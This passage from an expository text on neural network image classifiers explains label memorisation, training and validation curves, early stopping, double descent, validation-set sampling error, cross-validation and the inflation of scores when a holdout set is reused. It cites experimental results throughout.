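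The "single examples" are training images whose kind appears only once in the training set, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of such a kind. Each single example that the network misclassifies adds $\tau_1$ to its error on new images.

Feldman works through an example with a Zipf distribution, where the second most common kind of image is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training images, $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/$n$, and about 17% of the training images are the only one of their kind. A network that guessed the labels of these images among ten equally common classes would get a tenth of them right and so get about 15% of the training set wrong. This would add 0.15 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the best possible error of about 15%.

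The penalty almost disappears if hardly any images belong to kinds with a frequency near $1/n$. It also shrinks when the labels are less reliable, because a single label is then weaker evidence about its kind. When a mislabelled image's kind has many other examples, the network can infer the correct label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. So the argument does not imply that networks should memorise every label.

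### The objection from regularised networks

Arpit and colleagues concluded that memorisation is not necessary for learning, because in their experiments regularisation limited the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy.

Feldman replied that the regularised networks still memorised true labels. Nearly all of them reached almost perfect training accuracy, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. A gap that large implies a substantial average memorisation score. Only two methods had slightly lower training accuracy, around 97%, and for those two a weaker ability to fit random labels did go with lower test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang add that even the regularised networks fitted a sizeable fraction of the random labels.

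The reply succeeds as a defence. Fitting every random label is far harder than fitting the unusual images in an ordinary training set, so a network can lose the first ability and keep the second. But the reply doesn't show that memorising those images was needed for 78% accuracy. Testing that requires networks that memorise less on true labels.

Differentially private training provides some evidence that memorisation helps. It limits how much any single training example can change the trained network, so it limits label memorisation. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same networks without privacy. Most of the examples that private networks get wrong are unusual, which fits the long-tail argument. However, private training may also interfere with learning common patterns, so reduced memorisation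 may not explain the entire drop in accuracy.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same effect. In its model, a network recognises typical images by a feature they share and tail images by memorising their individual noise, so private training affects tail images especially strongly. The model defines tail images by their extreme noise, so their dependence on memorisation follows largely from the definition.

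### Suppressing memorisation directly

In 2026, Becker and colleagues tested more directly whether memorisation helps. Their extra layer, which predicts the random label assigned to each training image, can also supply a penalty during training. The rest of the network learns to classify images correctly while making the random labels hard to predict, which discourages features specific to one image.

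On ImageNet, the penalty raised a vision transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered its training accuracy. Reshuffling the random labels at every epoch left nothing to memorise, and the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty reduced test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the difference seems to come from the dataset and not from the type of network.

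Part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 came from near-duplicates between its training and test sets, which networks can classify better by memorising, and the loss was smaller on a version without them. The number of training images also mattered. When networks were trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, although the networks memorised more. On ImageNet-LT, a version with few training images for some classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. When the researchers added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

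These results fit a conditional version of the long-tail argument, in which memorisation helps with rare kinds of image and can hurt where the data are plentiful or the labels unreliable. The gain on full ImageNet is awkward for a stronger version, because removing the 32% most memorised images had reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But removing images takes away everything the network could learn from them, while the penalty keeps the images and only discourages image-specific features. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the memorisation score and the random-label accuracy of individual images was only 0.08, so the penalty also suppresses something other than what the score measures.

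*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theoretical case for memorising by arguing that a network which has memorised rare features separately can also handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts the theoretical results but considers it unclear how far they apply to more typical datasets, and warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. That caution seems justified, because Feldman's theorem depends on frequencies that nobody can observe directly in a set like ImageNet. The influence pairs are evidence that the useful tail exists, but they don't show how large it is.

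### Where in the network memorisation happens

To estimate memorisation faster, Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks, but only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, instead of 18,099.

The collapse happened because the frozen layers had already trained on every image and its label, including the images left out when training a given last layer, and had placed the memorised images close to others of the same class. A new last layer could then label them correctly without training on them. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the "deep representation", meaning all the layers before the last. The experiment does not show which of those layers matter.

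In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found memorisation at the other end of the network. They trained networks on random labels, as in the 2016 experiments, but with heavy data augmentation (random crops, colour changes, mirroring and blends of two images). Each network had a large convolutional encoder followed by a small fully connected projector.

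The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and the encoder still learned useful features. A classifier that labelled each CIFAR-10 test image from the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar encoder features was 76.2% accurate, against 12.4% after training on random labels without augmentation and about 41% with untrained weights. Only the projector had memorised the random labels. Features from the encoder's layers predicted them no better than chance, while in the projector accuracy on the random labels rose above chance and accuracy on the true labels collapsed.

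They attribute this to augmentation producing more versions of each image than the network can memorise separately. When they gave every altered copy its own random label, the network could no longer fit them all in about a million training steps once there were enough copies. If all copies of an image share a label, the network can fit them more easily by learning features that stay the same when the image is cropped or recoloured. Such features also tend to group images of the same class. In a control experiment, they replaced the altered copies of each image with different photographs of the same true class, all under one random label. The features were then as poor as without augmentation, so the benefit depended on the copies closely resembling each other.

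The two findings come from different setups, so they do not contradict each other, and neither supports a general rule about where in a network memorisation happens. Feldman and Zhang used true labels, milder augmentation and a network with a single layer after its convolutional part. Anagnostidis and colleagues used random labels and added a separate projector with its own hidden layer, where the network could memorise those labels.

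Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested the common belief that memorisation happens in the last few layers. They changed 10% of training labels to wrong ones and trained convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

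In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, switching off an average of 5.1 channels (the outputs of single filters) was enough to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These channels were spread over several layers. Resetting and retraining layers gave similar results for unusual images with correct labels, which are closer to Feldman and Zhang's case than randomly labelled images are.

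They also showed that training can control where a network memorises images. During training, they kept some channels always active and switched others on only for particular images. After training on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, switching off the image-specific channels reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and most of the images the network newly got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset.

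Becker and colleagues found that features from a vision transformer's later layers identified individual images better than those from earlier layers. Applying their penalty only to the last of the twelve layers lowered random-label accuracy in that layer but raised it in layers 2 to 6. Applying it to all twelve layers prevented this shift to earlier layers, but the gain in test accuracy also disappeared.

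## What training and validation curves show about overfitting

Few people who train a classifier compute memorisation scores, which requires training thousands of networks. Most have a plot from a single training run, showing the network's loss and accuracy by epoch on the training images and on the validation split.

To plot the curves, the training program runs the network on every validation image at the end of each epoch, without changing any weights. It records the average loss and the percentage of images the network classifies correctly, then does the same for the training images. Many programs save time by using the training loss and accuracy already computed on each batch during the epoch. Those numbers average over weights that were changing, and they come from cropped, recoloured or blended images, often with dropout switched on. The validation images are unaltered, so validation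 accuracy can be higher than training accuracy early in a run. Measuring the generalisation gap properly requires a second pass over the unaltered training images with the weights fixed.

### Four common patterns

The run below is invented. It has ten classes and correct labels.

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 1.08 | 1.13 |
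| 30 | 91% | 83% | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 99% | 87% | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 120 | 100% | 87% | 0.002 | 0.74 |

The training and validation curves both improve up to epoch 30. The network is still learning patterns that carry over to new images, so stopping earlier would lower accuracy. If the two accuracy curves had flattened close together at 60%, the likely problem would have been underfitting, where the network is too small, too heavily regularised or too briefly trained to fit even its training images.

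By epoch 120 the network has fitted every training image, and validation accuracy has levelled off 13 points below training accuracy. This gap implies an average memorisation score of about 0.13. It is not evidence of overfitting in the strict sense, because validation accuracy was no higher at any earlier epoch.

A network can fit every training image and still do well on new ones, so 100% training accuracy is not by itself a sign of trouble. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks of increasing width on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. A network with 27,562 weights reached 100% training accuracy and 95.4% test accuracy. A network with 932,362 weights, about 34 times as many, also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was higher, at 96.9%.

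Between epochs 30 and 120 of the invented run, validation loss rises while validation accuracy improves slightly and then holds steady. The loss rises mostly because the network becomes more confident in its predictions.

The clearest sign of overfitting is validation accuracy that peaks and then falls by more than its sampling error. Such a fall is common when some training labels are wrong, but experiments with very long training runs have shown that accuracy can recover even then.

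### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy holds

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while loss depends on how much probability the correct class gets. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, is right on 90% of validation images, and always gives its chosen class the same probability $c$. Its validation loss is then

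$$-0.9 \ln c \; - \; 0.1 \ln(1-c)$$

The loss is 0.33 when $c$ is 0.90, 0.47 when $c$ is 0.99, and 0.69 when $c$ is 0.999. It roughly doubles although the predicted classes stay the same.

Training pushes $c$ upwards. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident about them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens in the simplest case, a linear classifier whose training examples a straight boundary can separate perfectly. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so the weights keep growing. After $t$ steps of gradient descent they are

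$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all.

The training loss falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. The loss on a validation image on the wrong side of the boundary grows roughly as $\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the training loss therefore falls about a thousandfold and the loss on that image about doubles. Meanwhile the boundary is still moving slowly towards the widest margin, which can improve accuracy. Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason why further training can help after training error reaches zero, even as validation loss rises. The proof covers linear classifiers and one restricted case of a deep network. Other training algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, may settle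 on a different boundary.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed the same pattern in a full-sized network, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, test loss and test error both dropped immediately. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They describe the network as overfitting the loss without overfitting the error.

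Overfitting can make a network's probabilities misleading. A network is well calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet was much more confident than it was accurate, while a small five-layer network from the 1990s did not have this problem. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and better with more weight decay. They could usually fix most of the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on the validation split. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

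Rising validation loss with steady accuracy is evidence of overconfidence. This matters a good deal for a program that refers uncertain medical scans to a doctor, but little for one that sorts holiday photographs.

### Early stopping

Early stopping is a way of choosing the number of epochs from the validation curve. The usual procedure has one setting, called patience.

1. Hold back a validation split.
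2. After each epoch, measure the network on it.
3. If the result is the best so far, save a copy of the weights and set a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop training and go back to the saved weights.

Suppose validation accuracy over eight epochs is 70, 76, 79, 78, 80, 79, 79 and 78%. With a patience of three, training stops after epoch 8 and returns the network from epoch 5, at 80%. With a patience of one, it stops after epoch 4 and returns the network from epoch 3, at 79%. Low patience saves computing time but makes a chance dip more likely to end the run.

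In the CIFAR-100 run of Guo and colleagues, stopping at the lowest validation loss would have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Validation accuracy is the better curve to follow when class labels must be reliable, while loss may be better when probabilities must be reliable, though temperature scaling may make the choice unnecessary.

Early stopping needs a validation split, which leaves fewer images for training. One remedy is to choose the training settings using a small split and then train again on all the images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this when adapting their pre-trained vision transformers to new datasets, holding back 1% of ImageNet, 2% of CIFAR and 10% of two smaller datasets to choose the learning rate. The validation accuracy at the chosen epoch also slightly overestimates accuracy on new images, as it does for any model chosen by its validation score.

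### Error as networks grow

Classical statistics predicts that validation error follows a U-shaped curve as networks get larger. A very small network has a high error because it cannot represent the pattern in the data. Error falls as the network grows, then rises again as the network becomes flexible enough to fit accidental details of its training images. On this view, a network large enough to fit every training image is too large.

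Belkin and colleagues had already shown that test error can fall again as a model grows past the size needed to fit its training set, and named this double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested it on modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of a ResNet18, whose layers have $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters, with $k = 64$ as the standard size. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. As $k$ rose, test error fell, climbed to a peak at about the size where the network could only just fit its training set, and fell again.

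Their explanation uses a quantity called effective model complexity. For a training procedure $T$, which includes the network, the number of epochs and the data augmentation, it is

$$\text{EMC}(T) = \max\{\, n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ images} \leq \varepsilon \,\}$$

A training procedure's effective model complexity is the largest number of images it can fit almost perfectly, with the training error tolerance $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that when this number is far below or far above the size of the training set, any change to the procedure that raises it lowers test error. When the two are close, raising it may help or harm. They acknowledge that they cannot specify in advance how close the two must be, so the conjecture predicts the location of the peak in test error much better than its width.

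Their intuition is that a network which can barely fit its training set has effectively only one way to do it, so fitting a few wrong labels distorts everything else. A much larger network can fit the same images in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels while keeping the general pattern. In an experiment that supports this, five networks were each trained on separately corrupted labels and then voted on every test image. The vote improved on a single network most near the peak in test error, as one would expect if networks there were unusually sensitive to noise. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post about the paper, gives the simpler example of a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve quite closely.

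The conjecture treats training time as another kind of size, and test error behaved accordingly. With 20% wrong labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found three kinds of curve over 4,000 epochs:

- In networks too small to fit the training set, test error fell throughout.
- In medium-sized networks that barely fitted it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again.

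In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the error fell, rose, then fell again to below its first minimum. Ordinary early stopping would have ended these runs at the first rise. However, few people train for 4,000 epochs, and early stopping loses little accuracy when the second fall is small.

Changes that make the training set harder to fit, such as more images, more wrong labels or data augmentation, moved the peak in test error towards larger networks. For convolutional networks of certain sizes, training on four times as many CIFAR-10 images did not lower test error, because the extra images moved the peak towards those sizes. Varying the strength of weight decay produced much the same curve as varying network size, with weaker decay acting like a larger network.

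#### How much depends on wrong labels

Most of the striking curves come from training sets with deliberately corrupted labels. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets' test error only plateaued near the point where the networks began to fit the whole training set, and the plateau grew into a peak as the researchers added label noise. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) found double descent in test error only with label noise, and the peaks grew as the noise increased from 20% to 60%.

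*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) tracked correctly and incorrectly labelled images separately. Every model learned the correctly labelled ones first, as in the experiments of Arpit and colleagues. Test performance recovered in only one model, and only after it had fitted both groups well.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that wrong labels merely stand in for any mismatch between the data and what the network can easily represent. Their best evidence is CIFAR-100, where test error peaked for both ResNets and simpler convolutional networks without added label noise. The ResNets' peak remained even when each network stopped at its best epoch, which removed the peak in most other settings. So double descent does not need corrupted labels, but someone with a clean dataset and sensible early stopping may never see it.

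Johannsen reports double descent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on MNIST test accuracy rose with network size and then levelled off, with no peak in error. On CIFAR-10, the supposed peak is at a network that had fitted only 45.8% of its training images, far from the point where a peak should appear, and its test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. This peak looks more like a result of unstable training than double descent.

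Label noise also changes how to read the curves of an ordinary run. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, a training accuracy above 80% means the network has fitted some of the wrong ones. If the validation labels come from the same source, even a perfect classifier would score only 80% on them. For $K$ classes, a share $p$ of labels replaced by random wrong ones, and a true error rate $e$, the measured error is

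$$p + e\left(1 - \frac{pK}{K-1}\right)$$

With ten classes and 20% label noise in the validation set, a true error of 10% is measured as 27.8%, and one of 20% as 35.6%. The validation curve is higher and flatter, but its lowest point is at the same epoch, so it still works for early stopping.

### Large networks on small image sets

Enlarging a network well past the fitting point can lower its accuracy on new images, although double descent suggests that it is safe. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found an early example in vision transformers. They trained two sizes on three datasets, then trained each network further on ImageNet at higher resolution. The table gives the final ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for networks that cut the image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide.

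| Initial training set | Base, 16 (86 million weights) | Large, 16 (307 million) | Base, 32 | Large, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 77.91 | 76.53 | 73.38 | 71.16 |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 81.28 | 80.99 |
| JFT-300M, 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 80.73 | 84.37 |

The larger network did worse than the smaller one when trained only on ImageNet, even though the researchers had tuned weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, which softens the target probabilities. It did clearly better when trained on 303 million images. This reversal makes it unlikely that the larger network did worse on ImageNet because it was harder to train, so overfitting is the natural explanation.

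In another experiment, models were trained on random subsets of JFT-300M without extra regularisation, and the best validation result from each run was kept. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that needed similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. On the smaller set, early stopping was not enough to bring the transformer up to the ResNet's performance.

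#### Histopathology images

Alfasly, Alabtah and Tizhoosh (2025), in *Overfitting in Histopathology Model Training*, varied the size of a vision transformer trained on 211,047 patches from microscope images of oesophageal cancer. They stopped training when validation loss had not improved for 15 epochs. The embedding size is the length of the vector that represents each patch. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

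| Embedding size | Training loss | Validation loss | Training F1 | Validation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 384 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 768 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1,536 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

They read the drop from 0.66 to 0.58 as overfitting. That may be right, but the largest network also fitted its training images slightly worse than the network half its size, which suggests a training problem. Making the transformer deeper did not cause a comparable drop. Validation F1 was 0.56 with one layer, 0.69 with 16 and 0.66 with 24. Across eight ResNets from the smallest to ResNet-152, validation F1 stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 with no trend.

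The validation patches came from a different hospital than the training patches, so part of the large gap in every network reflects the change of source, including any differences in staining and scanning. Loss and accuracy conflict again in the table, where the network with the lowest validation loss has a lower F1 score than the next two in size.

#### Five hundred images

The strongest evidence about large networks trained on small datasets comes from Brigato and Mougiakakou's *No Data Augmentation?* (2023). They trained Wide ResNets, which are residual networks with extra filters in each layer, on 50 CIFAR-10 images per class, with only mirroring and small shifts as augmentation. They tested on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set without duplicated images. Each row below adds one change to the row above.

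| Change | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Narrowest network, settings chosen on a small validation split | 53.3% |
| Settings chosen without a validation split | 56.9% |
| No momentum (a term that carries over part of the previous step) | 58.1% |
| Three times as wide | 62.8% |
| Ten times as wide | 65.2% |
| 75,000 training steps instead of 25,000 | 65.9% |
| Twenty-two times as wide | 66.5% |

Widening the network accounts for 7.7 of the 13.2 points gained, and the changes to training account for the other 5.5. The final network has about 83 million weights, or 165,000 per training image, and fits all 500 images. Under the classical account of overfitting, it should have performed very poorly on new images.

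The gain from width depended on weight decay. With very weak weight decay, the widest network beat the narrowest by about three points. When the researchers tuned weight decay as well as the learning rate, the gap was about seven points. This may explain part of the conflict with other studies, which often train larger networks with settings chosen for smaller ones.

The settings that scored best on the validation split, which was taken from the 500 images, were not the best on the test set. Brigato and Mougiakakou instead considered only networks that had reached 100% training accuracy, and chose the one whose weights had the smallest overall size after the first epoch. This measure tracked test loss closely. However, they developed the rule by comparing it with results on the same test images they used for the final score, so the 3.6-point gain from dropping the validation split may be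 partly overstated. They also tried only one dataset.

#### Augmentation, weight decay and pre-training

When a network fits every training image, its generalisation gap equals its validation error. Anything that raises validation accuracy without disturbing that fit, as strong augmentation can, narrows the gap by the same amount. Brigato and Mougiakakou list earlier results on the same 500 images for a Wide ResNet of fixed size. It scored 58.2% with mirroring and shifts, and 66.2% with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The two figures come from different papers, so other differences between the papers may account for some of the eight points.

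Vision transformers seem to gain even more from augmentation. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) credits the DeiT method with showing that transformers can train well on ImageNet alone, given automatic augmentation, image mixing and strong regularisation. The larger transformer's poor result in 2020 was therefore partly due to its training recipe.

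Later work trains transformers on smaller datasets. The thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) trains them from scratch, using a convolutional network's predictions as an extra training signal. On versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with few images in some classes, the transformer was more accurate than the convolutional network. *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026) replaces the learned patch vectors with coefficients of a fixed mathematical basis, so the network has less to learn from data. The paper reports results equal to or better than those of competing models on small medical and natural image sets.

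Weight decay affects the gap between the training and validation curves less predictably. It greatly helped the very wide networks trained on 500 images. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a smaller amount of weight decay than calibration did, so tuning for accuracy alone leaves a network overconfident.

Pre-training is the most reliable remedy for overfitting when the large dataset resembles the small one. Using ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet for pre-training raised the ImageNet accuracy of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' smaller 16-pixel transformer by about 6 points, and that of the larger one by nearly 9. The smaller model's accuracy on flower photographs rose from 89.5% to 99.4%. Pre-training the smaller model to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images also helped. It reached 79.9% on ImageNet, 2 points higher than training from scratch and 4 points lower than pre-training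 with labels.

The benefit of pre-training is less certain for images unlike photographs. In *OCT Data is All You Need*, Han and De Wilde (2025) trained one vision transformer from scratch and another pre-trained on ImageNet-21k to sort cross-sectional retinal scans into four diagnostic classes. With about 2,000 training scans, both reached about 91% accuracy. With about 400, the pre-trained network learned faster at first but ended at 57.4%, while the one trained from scratch reached 60.4%. Han and De Wilde suggest that retinal scans differ too much from photographs for the pre-trained features to help. That is plausible, but the smaller experiment had only about 100 test images, so the difference in accuracy is about three scans.

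## How precise a validation split is, and what reusing it does

How much an accuracy figure can vary by chance depends mostly on the number of held-out images. Han and De Wilde's two transformers could easily have ranked in the opposite order on another 100 retinal scans from the same source.

### Sampling error

Suppose a finished network would correctly classify a share $p$ of all the images its source could supply. Each held-out image then counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent images divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

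$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy $p$. For a network with 80% accuracy tested on 200 images, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the range is 5.5 points either way. For a network with 90% accuracy tested on 10,000 images, the range is 0.6 points either way.

| Held-out images | 95% range at 80% accuracy | 95% range at 90% accuracy |
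|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 | ±4.2 |
| 500 | ±3.5 | ±2.6 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 | ±1.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±0.6 |

Halving the range takes four times as many images. Getting it down to one point at 80% accuracy takes about 6,100.

The true accuracy $p$ is unknown, so in practice people put the measured accuracy into the formula. This works badly near 100%. For a network that gets 50 out of 50 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible score, runs from 92.9% to 100% for that network. For 90% on 2,000 images it runs from 88.6% to 91.3%, almost the same as the simple formula gives.

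Comparing two networks on the same images needs a different calculation, because only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If, out of $n$ images, network A alone is right on $b$ and network B alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For example, if A alone is right on 14 of 200 images and B alone on 6, A leads by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so the lead could still be luck. If two networks with 80% accuracy made unrelated mistakes on 200 images, the standard error of the difference would be 4 points.

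The formula treats the network as fixed, but training again on a different split also changes the result. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the combined variation for eight CIFAR-10 networks. They repeated the whole process with a new data split and a new search for settings each time, and the test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 points. The formula alone predicts 0.20 to 0.25 points for their test sets of about 11,040 images, so sampling error probably accounts for most of the variation.

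### Cross-validation

Images held back for validation can't be used for training. With 500 labelled images, holding back 100 leaves 400 for training and gives a range of ±7.8 points at 80% accuracy. Holding back 250 narrows the range to ±5 points but leaves only 250 for training, so the network will probably be worse.

Cross-validation avoids part of this trade-off by using every image for both purposes at different times.

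1. Shuffle the images and divide them into $k$ equal parts, called folds, with the same mix of classes in each. Five and ten are common choices for $k$.
2. Train a network on all the folds but one, and test it on the remaining fold.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting from a fresh network every time.
4. Average the $k$ accuracies.
5. After comparing several settings this way, train a final network on all the images with the best settings.

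With 500 images and five folds, each network trains on 400 images, and the average is taken over 500 predictions, each from a network that had not seen the image. The range shrinks from about ±7.8 points to about ±3.5. Each setting takes five training runs, so comparing 30 settings takes 150 runs, plus one for the final network.

The average describes networks trained on 80% of the data, so it tends to be slightly lower than the final network's accuracy. The five networks share most of their training images, so their results are not independent and the range of ±3.5 points is approximate. Bengio and Grandvalet showed in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validated score is unbiased for every data distribution. Unless a group split keeps near-identical images in the same fold, every fold can contain near-copies of images its network was trained on.

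Cross-validation also cannot detect a difference between the available images and those the network will later classify. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They divided the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts and trained on four of them plus the original test set, which kept the number of training images at 50,000. A VGG network, a standard convolutional design, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five held-out parts. The same design scored 84.9% on 2,000 new images collected to match CIFAR-10.

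### The best of many models

The best of many noisy validation scores is usually too high. Suppose 30 networks all have a true accuracy of 80%, make unrelated mistakes, and are tested on the same 200 validation images. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. The largest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the top network would score about 85.8%. On new images it would score about 80%.

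| Networks tried | Inflation, 200 images at 80% | Inflation, 10,000 images at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 points | 0.35 points |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.75 |

These figures are upper estimates. Real candidates differ in quality, so the best score partly reflects a better network. They also tend to get the same images wrong. If the 200 images happen to be easy, all 30 scores rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage over the others. Only the luck that differs between networks affects which one wins. If two networks are both right or both wrong on a share $a$ of the images, and each has accuracy $p$, the inflation from picking a winner shrinks by a factor of about

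$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{2p(1-p)}}$$

At 80% accuracy, networks with unrelated mistakes agree in this sense on 68% of images, and the factor is 1. If they agree on 95%, the inflation falls from 5.8 points to 2.3. If they agree on 99%, which is plausible for near-copies of one network, it is about one point.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this agreement for 66 ImageNet models. The average pair agreed on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. By the formula above, this similarity reduces the inflation by about a third. An automated search for CIFAR-10 network designs produced models that agreed on 97.5% of images. Their accuracy was 96.8%, so they would have agreed on 93.8% even if their mistakes had been unrelated, and the reduction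 is again about a third. Similarity reduces the inflation by a large amount only when the candidates are nearly the same network.

### Choosing the next model from the last score

The calculation so far assumes that someone draws up the list of models before seeing any scores. In that case a standard result guarantees, with probability $1-\delta$, that all $k$ validation scores lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

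of the true accuracies. The guarantee has to hold for any models, so it is loose. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 30 models, it gives 13 points for 200 images and 1.9 points for 10,000. Because the number of models appears only inside a logarithm, testing 3,000 models on the 10,000 images raises the limit only to 2.4 points.

Most people choose each new model after seeing earlier scores instead of working from a fixed list, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. A score on $n$ images can take $n+1$ values, and each value might lead to a different next model. After $k$ rounds the process could have reached up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $k$, so the possible error is on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 3,000 models and 10,000 images this is about 55 percentage points, which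 is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

A simple attack shows that the adaptive limit is not just an artefact of the proof. The attacker starts with 500 "models" that guess at random on 10,000 images from two equally common classes. Each model scores close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The attacker reverses the answers of those below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 500 on each image. The vote scores about 57% on those 10,000 images, because the scores leak a little information about every label, but it scores 50% on new images.

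Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found the same effect in a procedure much closer to ordinary practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as features and a random label. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then classified each example by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Neither cross-validation nor resampling would have fixed this, because the procedure would still have used the same data to choose the features and to test the result.

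Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what each test reveals. The version they call Thresholdout works as follows.

1. Keep the held-out examples where only the algorithm can read them. Set a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of failed checks.
2. For each new model, compare its training accuracy with its held-out accuracy.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, which itself carries a little random noise, report the training accuracy.
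4. Otherwise report the held-out accuracy with noise added, and take one off the budget.
5. Stop answering once the budget is used up.

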